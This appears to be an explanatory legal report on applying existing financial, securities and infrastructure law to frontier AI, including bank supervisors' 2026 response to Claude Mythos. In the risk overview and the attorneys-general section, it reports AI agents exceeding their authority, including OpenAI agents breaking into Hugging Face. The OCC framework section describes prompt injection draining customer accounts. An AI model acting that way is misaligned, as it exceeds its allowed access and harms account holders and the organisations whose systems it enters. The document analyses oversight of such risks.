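# Applying existing securities, financial stability and critical-infrastructure law to frontier AI risks

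## What existing law can reach, and the limits on stretching it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents built on them. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or a company's accounts. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, train these models. They are called developers, to distinguish them from the businesses that use the models. Congress has passed no general statute on frontier AI, so American regulators who want to act on its risks work with statutes written for stock markets, banks, power grids and water systems. Regulators in the EU, the UK and Australia have turned to similar laws, though the EU also has a dedicated AI Act.

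### Four risks and three bodies of law

Four risks come up repeatedly. Criminals or hostile states can use a capable model to find and exploit software flaws, and because banks and utilities run much of the same software, one flaw can expose many of them at once. This worry prompted the campaign that bank supervisors began in 2026 over Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. An agent can also exceed its authority, for instance by entering a computer system when no person intended it to. A third risk is dependence on a few suppliers. If hundreds of banks rely on one model or one cloud host, an outage hits them all together. Finally, a developer can run out of money, since developers spend heavily on chips and data centres ahead of revenue. A failure would cause large losses for shareholders and lenders and leave customers without a service they had built into their work.

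Legislatures wrote the laws that regulators now apply with dangers other than frontier AI in mind. Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933 and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 after the crash of 1929 to protect investors. A company that sells shares to the public must still disclose material facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can pursue anyone who misleads or manipulates the market. Disclosure law does not stop a company from selling a dangerous product if the company describes the danger honestly.

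Banking and financial stability law protects depositors and the wider financial system. Its main tool is supervision, in which officials continually examine regulated firms and can demand changes before anyone proves a breach. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of financial regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. FSOC monitors systemic risk, the risk that trouble at one firm or service disrupts the whole financial system. The EU has since added the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which governs technology risk in finance.

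Critical-infrastructure law protects assets and services, such as power, water and payments, whose failure would seriously harm a country. The US has separate statutes and regulators for different sectors, while the EU and Australia have statutes that cover many sectors.

The three bodies of law fit the four risks unevenly. Cyberattacks and supplier outages threaten things that these laws protect directly. Securities law applies to a developer's collapse if the public holds its shares, and financial stability law applies only if the losses spread. An agent that breaks into a small company's server may harm nobody these laws were meant to protect.

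### Three routes from an old law to a model

Existing law most easily reaches regulated firms that use AI. A bank has to manage its risks whatever software it runs, and its supervisor needs no new power to ask about a model. Jack Corrigan and Owen Daniels make the general case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, citing the Federal Aviation Administration, whose authority to set minimum safety standards for aircraft, engines and appliances applies whether or not AI is on board. They argue that agencies can start without waiting for Congress, and that it is easier to teach aviation or banking experts how AI works than to teach AI experts every industry.

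The argument rests on the premise, which Corrigan and Daniels state openly, that AI systems are tools people use in areas some regulator already covers. This seems right for an autopilot or a credit model. It is much weaker for a frontier model itself, which its developer trains for no particular industry, and for an agent that does damage during the developer's testing, before any regulated firm has bought it. Corrigan and Daniels concede that some applications probably fall outside regulators' existing authority.

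Regulators can also reach third-party providers, the outside companies, such as cloud hosts and model suppliers, whose services regulated firms depend on. They can do this indirectly, by telling banks what to demand in their contracts, or directly, by designation. Designation is a formal decision that brings a named company under a regime that would not otherwise apply to it. Klarman and Conner (2024), in *A Roadmap for Regulating High-Risk AI Under Existing US Law*, proposed designating leading cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google as "systemically important financial market utilities" under Dodd-Frank, which would place them under the Federal Reserve. But Congress wrote that category for systems that transfer, clear and settle payments and securities, so the proposal would stretch the statute.

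Duties on the developer itself are the rarest. A developer takes them on when it does something a statute already covers, such as selling shares to the public or running a data centre in a country that treats data centres as infrastructure. The duty applies only to that activity. A company's duty to provide investors with a truthful prospectus, for example, does not give the SEC a say in how the company trains its next model.

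### Four questions to ask of any power

The regulatory perimeter is the line between the persons and activities a statute covers and those it does not. Much of the argument over applying old law to AI is about where that line runs, but coverage is only one of four questions to answer in every case. The others are what triggers the regulator's power, what the regulator can order, and which harms count.

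The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices across most of commerce under Section 5 of its statute, which covers developers that sell models. The threshold for unfairness is fairly low because injury need only be likely, provided that it is substantial, that consumers cannot reasonably avoid it and that benefits do not outweigh it. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, points to earlier data-security cases to show what remedies the FTC can obtain. Most of those cases ended in settlements under which companies adopted specified security practices and accepted outside audits, and in several the company had to delete models it had developed with illegally collected data.

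The harm that counts under Section 5 of the FTC Act is injury to consumers, which limits how far the FTC could use it to regulate frontier AI. The Institute reported that commentators thought Section 5 would be an "awkward tool" against national-security risks such as weapons development.

### Statutes, rules and guidance

What a regulator can order also depends on the legal instrument it uses. A statute is a law passed by the legislature, and a US agency can make rules, inspect, issue orders and punish only where a statute gives it the power to do so. A rule is binding law that the agency makes under such a power, usually after publishing a draft and considering public comments. Guidance explains how the agency interprets the law or what it expects of firms, but is not binding by itself.

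Some statutes let agencies act faster. Under US export controls, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement immediately by sending a company a letter, without public comment. The Institute for Law & AI cites the letter Nvidia received on August 26, 2022, which covered sales of certain chips to China and Russia.

For banks, guidance is closer to a rule than the definitions suggest, because a bank that ignores examiners' advice must explain itself when they return, and they can demand changes. Firms without a standing supervisor have more room to resist. For example, when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to add cybersecurity to water-system inspections, states sued and it withdrew the measure. Once a dispute reaches a court, the outcome depends on the statute.

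### Who decides what an old statute means

For forty years, American agencies had an advantage in such disputes. Under the *Chevron* decision of 1984, when a statute was silent or ambiguous on a point, a court had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the court would not have chosen. The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The case concerned a federal fisheries rule that required some herring boats to hire observers at their own expense, at up to $710 a day. The agency estimated that this could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20 percent. The statute allowed the agency to require observers, but it named three groups that had to pay for them, and the Atlantic herring fleet was not among them. One appeals court found the text not "wholly unambiguous" and deferred to the agency. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*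 and held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, because the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires them to decide "all relevant questions of law". The Court reasoned that a statute has one best reading and that any other reading by an agency is impermissible.

Under the decision, judges may still find an agency's interpretation persuasive, especially if the agency reasoned carefully, adopted the view soon after the statute was enacted and has held it ever since. If an agency first interpreted a 1934 statute to cover AI in 2026, its interpretation would be less persuasive because it would be new and come long after enactment.

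The more important basis for agency action is the discretion Congress often grants on purpose, by letting an agency define a term or by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". A court then decides how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. Securities law contains many such grants. The Exchange Act, for example, lets the SEC require the disclosures it finds necessary or appropriate to protect investors. The SEC could plausibly use that wording to require listed developers to say more about the risks of their models. It would have very little basis for setting a safety standard, because the text ties the grant to protecting investors.

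### When the claim of power is very large

The major questions doctrine is another obstacle to ambitious readings of existing law. The U.S. Supreme Court applied it in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022). Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must set emission limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction". For decades the agency had based those limits on measures that made the regulated plant itself run more cleanly. In 2015 it read "system" to include shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar, and set limits so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without some shift of this kind. The agency projected that coal's share of national generation would fall from 38 percent in 2014 to 27 percent in 2030.

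The Court held that Congress had not given the EPA that authority. An agency must show "clear congressional authorization" in "extraordinary cases", where the history, breadth, and economic and political significance of the power it claims give a court reason to hesitate. The word "system" was far from clear enough. The Court also doubted the EPA's claim because the provision was old and rarely used, the agency had never before claimed such a power under it, Congress had repeatedly considered and rejected a similar programme for carbon, and running the electricity grid was outside the agency's expertise.

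An agency that interpreted a 1930s statute as allowing it to license frontier models would face most of these objections. A banking supervisor could ask lenders how they would cope with losing a model supplier without raising most of them, because supervisors routinely check how banks manage their risks. The doctrine therefore most constrains attempts to regulate developers directly.

It is debatable how much force the major questions doctrine still has. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not authorise tariffs. Only three of the six relied on the doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026).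 The other three, including Justice Kagan, thought the ordinary tools of interpretation were enough. Ronald Levin, a professor of administrative law, concludes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) that the doctrine may prove less significant than it had seemed, partly because Justice Barrett now describes her version of it as plain statutory interpretation.

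Levin is probably right about the votes, but agencies should take little comfort from them. Kagan's group reached the same result without the doctrine, in part by noting how explicitly Congress delegates tariff power when it means to. A statute stretched too far can fail on an ordinary reading. (All of this is American law. Courts in the EU, the UK and Australia also police the limits of a regulator's powers, but under their own tests.)

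### An early ranking of the available powers

The Institute for Law & AI examined in a memorandum how much of a full oversight regime the US government could build without new legislation. Such a regime would track and license the hardware for frontier AI, as well as the creation and release of models. The institute concluded that a complete regime would almost certainly require new legislation from Congress. It also ranked existing powers by how useful they might be for parts of such a regime, and judged five particularly promising.

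The Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that gives the government broad powers to gather information from industry, ranked first. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had relied on it to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Congress had last renewed the Act only until September 2025. Export controls ranked second. They are already used for chips, but they generally do not apply to openly published software, and restricting publication could breach the First Amendment. IEEPA ranked third. The tariff ruling narrows it only partly, since the Court contrasted taxation with IEEPA's established use to control dealings with foreign parties. The Biden administration's plan to make cloud companies identify their foreign customers looks more like that established use. The last two of the five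 were conditions on federal funding, which a developer can escape by declining the money, and the FTC's powers.

The ranking includes no securities or financial stability statutes, even among its more speculative entries, such as the Atomic Energy Act and copyright law. The closest entry to infrastructure law is an emergency power in the Communications Act of 1934 to close or take over certain electronic devices, which no President has used. The Defense Production Act is also relevant because its definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure. Securities and financial stability statutes are missing largely because the Institute asked which laws could support licensing. Disclosure duties and bank supervision are poor tools for licensing models, but they may still help with a supplier outage or a developer's hidden losses.

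A broader survey from June 2024 did cover the financial regulators. In *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues made more than 80 recommendations to federal agencies and included a chapter on bodies such as the SEC, the Federal Reserve and FSOC. They published before *Loper Bright*, though they expected the ruling, and did not analyse the litigation risk of their proposals. The Institute also declined to estimate that risk, reasoning that a lawsuit's outcome would depend too heavily on how an agency used the power.

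## How bank supervisors responded to Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few large technology and finance companies access to Claude Mythos but withheld it from the public. The company said a user could direct the model to find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser, which banks depend on. On April 7, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury at short notice. They wanted to make sure the banks knew of the risk and were defending their systems, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

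Officials invited the chief executives of banks including Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all the invited banks as systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's presence as a sign that the concern was systemic risk rather than the administration's separate dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg did not report that officials gave any orders or set any deadlines. Officials do not need statutory authority to invite bankers to a meeting, and the bankers had good reason to attend because federal examiners review their banks year-round.

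### From a warning in Washington to a deadline in Frankfurt

Other central banks reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on April 10 to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England planned a similar meeting with bank and insurance executives. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, wrote in its spring risk report, published on May 7, that AI was transforming cyber threats while giving banks new ways to manage them (RegReport, *New AI products on market present possible risks, benefits*, 2026).

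On May 15, Britain's FCA, which regulates the conduct of financial firms, published a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They judged that current models could already outdo a skilled human attacker, at greater speed and scale and at lower cost. They said firms should therefore make sure their directors understand the threat, repair more flaws and do so faster, keep track of outside software and be able to recover quickly. In a footnote, they said they did not intend to introduce new expectations. Australia's bank regulator, APRA, and its markets regulator, ASIC, also sent letters to the firms they oversee.

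The most demanding request came from the European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest euro zone banks. On July 7, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, by its chief supervisor Claudia Buch (2026), gave each bank until October 31 to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, banks were to speed up patching (installing fixes for known flaws), improve monitoring and check their suppliers; in the longer term, they were to replace outdated technology and strengthen recovery. Buch also told them to deal without delay with weaknesses found by earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. In return, she postponed an annual IT questionnaire by five months and offered to adjust some inspections.

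InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110. Pape's *ECB tells banks* (2026) notes that they include the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley. Those American groups now had a written deadline from the ECB, but had so far received only warnings from US authorities.

On the same day, the European Systemic Risk Board, an EU body that monitors risks to the whole financial system, published a warning it had adopted on June 25. Its scenarios ranged from a slow loss of confidence in smaller banks to coordinated attacks on payment, clearing and settlement systems, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*. The Board thought that incidents could spread through shared software and suppliers, and that depositors might run from firms or countries that looked less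 secure. Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* reports that the time to respond had shrunk from days to minutes.

The Bank of England presented its half-yearly Financial Stability Report the same day. Governor Andrew Bailey called the ECB's warning "sensible" but told reporters that his own approach was "not about issuing edicts". He preferred to bring firms together to share what they knew about vulnerabilities. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, called for a lighter touch on lower-risk uses of AI. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from major economies, followed with a letter on August 31.

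By October the supervisors' questions had become more specific. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Reuters, in Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to examine "bare metal" recovery, a backup entirely independent of a bank's main technology. Such systems are expensive, and the authorities intended to work with the industry rather than impose new requirements. Euro zone supervisors were asking banks to map where they and their suppliers used AI, and to show that they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way.

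Three weeks after the ECB's deadline, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review had found deficiencies at 92 percent of lenders, and that nearly three-quarters had received poor scores. The review did not assess the action plans, but its findings suggest that Buch was asking for faster security work from banks that had not yet completed work on slower timelines. She promised to compare the plans and share the conclusions with the banks, though not necessarily to publish them.

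### The powers behind the requests

Much of what the authorities published in these months had no legal force of its own. The European Systemic Risk Board can warn and advise other authorities but cannot order a bank to act, and the Financial Stability Board has no statutory power. A letter from a bank's own supervisor is different because the supervisor has powers over the bank that it can use if necessary.

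In the United States, the two most important provisions are in the Federal Deposit Insurance Act, and both can apply to AI risks although neither mentions AI. Section 39 (12 U.S.C. 1831p-1) requires the banking agencies to set safety-and-soundness standards, including standards for internal controls and information systems. If a bank fails to meet a standard, its agency can require a corrective plan, and can issue an order if the bank does not submit an acceptable plan or carry it out. Section 8 (12 U.S.C. 1818) lets an agency issue a cease-and-desist order against a bank that engages in an "unsafe or unsound practice" or breaks the law.

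The British statement rests on operational resilience rules. Firms must identify their important business services, such as payments, and set an impact tolerance for each. The tolerance is the maximum disruption possible before customers suffer intolerable harm or the financial system is at risk, and firms usually express it as a length of time. They must be able to stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. This requirement explains the interest in bare metal recovery. If a bank has set a tolerance of one day for payments, its supervisor can ask how it would restore them within a day after an attack had destroyed its main systems.

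The ECB relies on DORA and on its own supervisory review, which scores each bank and can lead to higher capital requirements or orders to fix weaknesses. Each bank sent its action plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, the officials who examine it continuously and will monitor its progress. The ECB planned no penalties for failing to comply, according to InfoCom, though it could use the plans to compare banks and intervene where it found gaps. Linklaters, in *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026), also interprets the letter as a use of DORA to direct attention to cyber resilience. The legal approaches of the ECB and UK supervisors therefore differ less than Bailey's remark suggests. Both apply existing rules, but the ECB added a deadline and a written plan that it can hold a bank to.

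Australia's APRA also has binding standards in reserve, on information security and on operational risk.

### A worked example: the bank that patches too slowly

Suppose a US national bank takes 30 days to patch a critical flaw, while attackers with AI tools need two days to turn a newly published flaw into a working attack (these numbers are illustrative). The bank is then exposed for 28 days each time. An examiner's options depend on a rule that the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued on August 27, which took effect on November 2.

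The examiner begins by collecting facts, including the patching records, a list of internet-facing systems and the reasons for the delays. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026) requires examiners to rely on objective facts and sound reasoning and to share the basis of a formal finding with the bank.

Next, the examiner has to show that the practice is "contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation". This may be hard, because if most comparable banks also take 30 days, the bank can reply that it meets the accepted standard, even if attackers have made that standard obsolete. The examiner could point to a year of official calls for faster patching, but the test depends on industry practice, which changes more slowly than the abilities of new models.

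The examiner must then connect slow patching to the bank's financial condition, meaning its capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Suppose the bank has 12 critical flaws a year, each with a 1 percent chance of being successfully attacked during the 28 days, and a successful attack would cost most of a year's earnings. If the flaws are independent, the chance of at least one such loss is about 11 percent in a year, and the cumulative chance passes 50 percent during the sixth year.

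Those numbers could support three different outcomes:

- **A supervisory observation.** The examiner notes a weakness. The bank does not have to correct it or show it to its board.
- **A matter requiring attention (MRA).** This is a formal finding that the bank has to address. The examiner needs to show that material harm "could reasonably be expected" if the practice continues under current or foreseeable conditions. An 11 percent yearly chance of losing most of a year's earnings plausibly meets that test.
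- **An unsafe or unsound practice.** Here material harm must be "likely", and not merely possible. The bank would say that 11 percent is not likely. The examiner could answer that the definition asks what happens if the practice continues and sets no time limit.

The threshold for material harm also falls as a bank's size, risks and complexity increase. OCC (2026) confirms that the agency may take enforcement action against a large bank over practices that would not lead to similar action against a community bank.

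If the examiner issues an MRA, it could call for a complete inventory of internet-facing systems, a four-day limit for applying critical patches to them, enough staff to meet that limit, and temporary protection where no safe patch exists. The four-day limit would cut the exposure from 28 days to two. If the risk falls in proportion, the yearly chance of a serious loss drops below 1 percent.

Requiring banks to patch every system at the same speed would be a mistake. Banks test patches before installing them because a faulty patch can cause an outage. The ESRB (2026) warned that a surge in critical flaws could force banks to choose between remaining exposed to attack and testing patches less.

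If the bank misses its deadlines, the OCC can require a formal plan under Section 39 and then order the bank to carry it out. It can also start cease-and-desist proceedings under Section 8, which the bank may contest at a hearing or settle by consent. The OCC can issue a temporary order before those proceedings end if, for example, the bank's practice is likely to cause insolvency or a significant loss of assets or earnings. The statute quoted in the Federal Register (2026) also allows fines of up to $25,000 a day for a reckless unsafe practice that forms part of a pattern or is likely to cause more than a minimal loss, and larger fines for knowing conduct that causes a substantial loss. The FDIC can end a bank's deposit insurance, although this seems very unlikely over patching alone.

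An MRA that doesn't meet the financial test can still rest on an actual violation of a banking law or regulation. Slow patching may not support an MRA on this basis. The agencies' information security standards are guidelines issued partly under Section 39, so a bank could dispute whether falling short of them is a "violation". The OCC has also proposed handling violations it considers technical outside the MRA process.

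American regulators therefore spent 2026 warning banks about Mythos while making it harder to issue the findings that usually follow such warnings. The regulators argued that examiners had spent too much effort on policies and paperwork, and that the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed the need to concentrate on material financial risk. Critics replied that the rule would keep examiners from catching operational problems early. The critics have the better case on cyber risk. Slow patching is primarily a management failure, and Mondaq's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency* notes that management is the only component of the standard bank rating that the definition of financial harm leaves out.

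Critics also objected that the rule looks at each bank alone. The agencies answered that risks to the whole system are not the focus of these particular powers, and that better-run banks would strengthen the system anyway. But a flaw in shared software was exactly what worried officials about Mythos. Every bank could fall below the threshold for an MRA while all of them ran the same unpatched program. (The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices* (2026).)

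European supervisors would approach the same bank differently. In London, leaving a flaw unpatched for 30 days would not in itself be a breach, but the bank would have to show that an attack through the flaw would not stop payments for longer than the bank's impact tolerance allowed. Harm to customers would count even if the bank could absorb the loss. In Frankfurt, the supervisory team would compare the 30 days with the bank's duties under DORA and with what other banks had promised in their plans.

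### AI agents inside the bank

Banks also use frontier AI themselves, and American regulators initially took a lighter approach to that use. On April 17, ten days after the meeting at the Treasury, the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a faulty model. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also states that examiners will not criticise banks for departing from the guidance, even where it applies. The agencies said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. A critic in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to sort out agentic AI for themselves.

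The law still covers agents, even though the guidance excludes them. If a bank lets an agent move money and the agent makes a wrong transfer, Sections 8 and 39 apply as they would to any other failure of control. The guidance is unenforceable, so including agents would not have compelled anyone to do anything. But it would have given banks and examiners a shared account of good practice, and without one it is harder to prove that a bank has departed from generally accepted standards.

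On September 24, the attorneys general of 24 states, the District of Columbia and American Samoa asked Congress to regulate AI (counted from the signatories listed in EFE's *Veinticinco estados de EE. UU. instan al Congreso a regular la inteligencia*). They wrote that unchecked AI "could soon threaten our financial system, critical infrastructure, and national security" (quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*). Their main evidence was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They asked for safety tests overseen by specialists under uniform federal standards, public findings after incidents, and continued power for the states, according to Infobae's *Una coalición de fiscales estatales de EEUU pide al Congreso una regulación* (2026). *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) contrasts the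 letter with the banking agencies' record of excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

The next day Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued instead in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already had tools to make sure banks' systems operate safely. He accepted that the guidance had stopped short of rules. His position is compatible with that of the attorneys general, because he was writing about banks that use AI and they were writing mainly about the companies that build it.

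Events soon supported Harker's half of the argument. By mid-October the three federal agencies were asking banks of all sizes how they used agents in cyber defence and whether they ran Chinese-developed models. They also asked what kept an agent from exceeding its authority, whether a human approved key decisions, whether the bank could reconstruct what an agent had done, and how the bank would shut an agent down. But the Khaleej Times also reported that the agencies were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

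On November 4, the OCC issued a framework for its examiners that covers the generative and agentic AI left out in April. It has 16 components, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, including limits on what an agent may access and procedures for reversing harmful actions. Risk depends on what a system can do rather than how advanced it is, so a simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, an example reported in Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026). The framework also addresses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent will read (Steptoe, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, 2026).

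The OCC's framework restored some of the shared account of good practice, but only as advice to examiners. A bank's departure from the framework is not by itself grounds for a matter requiring attention (MRA), according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

The framework does not settle how to treat AI agents that customers use to access their own accounts. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, argued in November that banks should not yet allow these agents access, because a successful prompt injection could empty an account. FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts* describes a Senate hearing at which Rebekah Jurata, nominated as an assistant Treasury secretary, would not say who should bear such a loss. She promised to work within the "existing legal framework".

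### Why none of this bound Anthropic

Every power described so far applies to the bank. An examiner can make a bank patch faster, restrict an AI agent or stop using a product. The examiner also has some power over the banks' AI suppliers, mostly through the banks' contracts. None of these powers lets a bank supervisor decide when Anthropic releases a model, who gets access to it or what tests it must pass before release.

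Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said in April that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release of Mythos "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had its own reasons for caution and had already planned a limited release. If it had refused to delay, Bessent and Powell could have told the banks to prepare, but the two officials could not have used banking law to stop the release.

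Because supervisors relied on agreement, Anthropic also chose who could use the model for defence. JPMorgan was in the first group with access, but euro zone banks still lacked it in July, when the ECB told them to prepare for models of this kind. European banks and regulators expressed frustration, but the ECB could not order an American developer to give them access. According to MFSA's *Frontier AI Models Could Strain Cyber Resilience in the Financial System*, the European Systemic Risk Board had called for a coordinated response that included financial institutions, AI providers, software companies and open-source maintainers. Of these, a bank supervisor can give direct orders only to the financial institutions.

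The US government did bind the developer directly once that summer, when the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, which it lifted in late June. Export law applies to whoever sends a controlled item abroad, so the duty fell on Anthropic and no bank had to be involved. But export law protects national security and foreign policy, and a restriction does not make a model safer for the Americans who can still use it. It also makes it harder for a foreign bank to test its defences against the model.

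## Bringing AI suppliers under financial oversight

Three laws give financial regulators some direct power over the companies that supply banks. The US Bank Service Company Act lets the banking agencies examine work that a bank has contracted out. The EU's DORA and the UK's critical third parties regime let financial regulators oversee suppliers that officials have designated as critical. Both regimes already cover the largest cloud hosts, through which banks can buy access to AI models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's first list of critical suppliers or among the nine companies the UK had designated by late November 2026.

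### How much finance depends on a few suppliers

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 British financial firms about AI and published the results on October 26, 2026. Outside suppliers provided 39 percent of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33 percent in 2024 and 17 percent in 2022 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). They provided 53 percent of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35 percent in 2024.

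Firms know much less about the AI systems they buy than about those they build. Only 24 percent of respondents reported deep knowledge of purchased systems, compared with 77 percent for systems built in-house, and 81 percent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. The practical case for direct oversight is that an official with a right to inspect may learn things a supplier would not tell a customer.

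In the same survey, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 percent of the relationships that firms reported, and the three largest sellers of access to models for 54 percent, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). These shares were 73 and 44 percent in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). The rise in concentration is less certain than the 2026 level. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and that most of the detailed findings rest on 105 firms.

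Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) presents a survey of financial firms, their technology vendors and regulators. OpenAI was the most widely used model supplier among financial firms, at 76 percent, followed by Google at 57 percent and Anthropic at 35 percent. These shares add up to 168 percent, so many firms must use more than one developer. Among regulators, 48 percent used OpenAI.

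These numbers measure how many firms use a supplier, not how badly they would suffer without it. A firm that uses GPT to draft emails could manage without it for a week. The cloud figures are more worrying, because firms described many of those relationships as both highly critical and hard to replace, and only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. Cloud hosting can also undo the benefit of using several models, because a bank that buys both Claude and GPT through the same host can lose both in one outage.

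### The Bank Service Company Act

Congress passed the Bank Service Company Act in 1962, when banks were forming joint companies to share the cost of processing cheques and keeping accounts. The Act covers both those companies and outside contractors. Under 12 U.S.C. 1867(c), when a bank has someone else perform "any services authorized under this chapter", the bank's federal agency can regulate and examine that work. No official has to designate the supplier first, and the supplier doesn't have to agree. Until 1978, a bank could not contract out such work unless both it and the supplier had assured the agency that the work would be open to examination, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*.

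Whether the Act applies to a model therefore depends on which services the chapter authorises. Section 1863 of the U.S. Code lists sorting cheques, calculating interest, preparing statements and "any other clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". Courts usually interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. On that approach, whether answering a query is a similar function depends on the query. A model that summarises loan files or drafts letters to customers does clerical work, and one that estimates how many borrowers will default does statistical work. Searching the bank's software for security flaws is much less like bookkeeping, and advising an executive on a merger is hardly like it at all.

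This result is awkward for a general-purpose product, since a bank may use one subscription for all of these tasks. Section 1864(f) gives the agencies a better argument. It allows a bank service company to perform any service, other than taking deposits, that the Federal Reserve had found permissible for bank holding companies by regulation before November 12, 1999. The Federal Reserve's list at that date included processing financial, banking or economic data. Section 1867(c) covers services authorised anywhere in the chapter, so an agency can argue that it covers a model answering questions about loans because the model is processing financial data, whether or not the task resembles bookkeeping.

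A supplier could object that Congress fixed the list long before anyone sold such models. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide the question without deferring to the agencies. The agencies would still have a fairly strong case, because the wording is broad and they have examined banks' technology suppliers under the Act for decades. The list probably covers most routine uses of a model in banking, but it is doubtful that it covers security testing, which is unfortunate after Mythos.

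The Act lets an agency examine contracted work "to the same extent" as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. For a model that helps assess loan applications, an examiner could ask for test results, access logs and security records, and could check for unlawful discrimination. The examiner can consider any harm that matters in an ordinary bank examination, including harm to customers. But the power applies to the service performed for the bank, and gives the examiner no obvious basis for asking about the supplier's other products.

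The agencies' enforcement powers are less clear. A company that banks own jointly is subject to cease-and-desist orders under Section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act as if it were a bank, but section 1867(c) has no matching provision for outside contractors. The agencies can issue regulations and orders needed to carry out the Bank Service Company Act, and in 2021 they relied on that Act, among other statutes, to require suppliers to tell banks about serious computer incidents. When the problem is at a single supplier, an agency can usually act more easily through the bank, which must notify the agency of a service contract within 30 days. The agency can then tell the bank to fix or end the arrangement.

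Some American financial regulators have no power to examine the suppliers of the institutions they oversee. Congress gave the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) temporary authority over suppliers in 1998 because of fears about the year-2000 computer bug, and let it lapse at the end of 2001. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, also lacks this authority. If a national bank and a credit union buy the same AI model service, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency can examine the supplier's work for the bank, but the NCUA can examine only the credit union and has to ask the supplier to cooperate.

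### DORA: designation by formula

Under DORA, three EU bodies known as the European Supervisory Authorities designate critical technology suppliers. They cover banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. Article 31 sets four criteria:

- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large-scale failure, considering how many firms it serves and the value of their assets;
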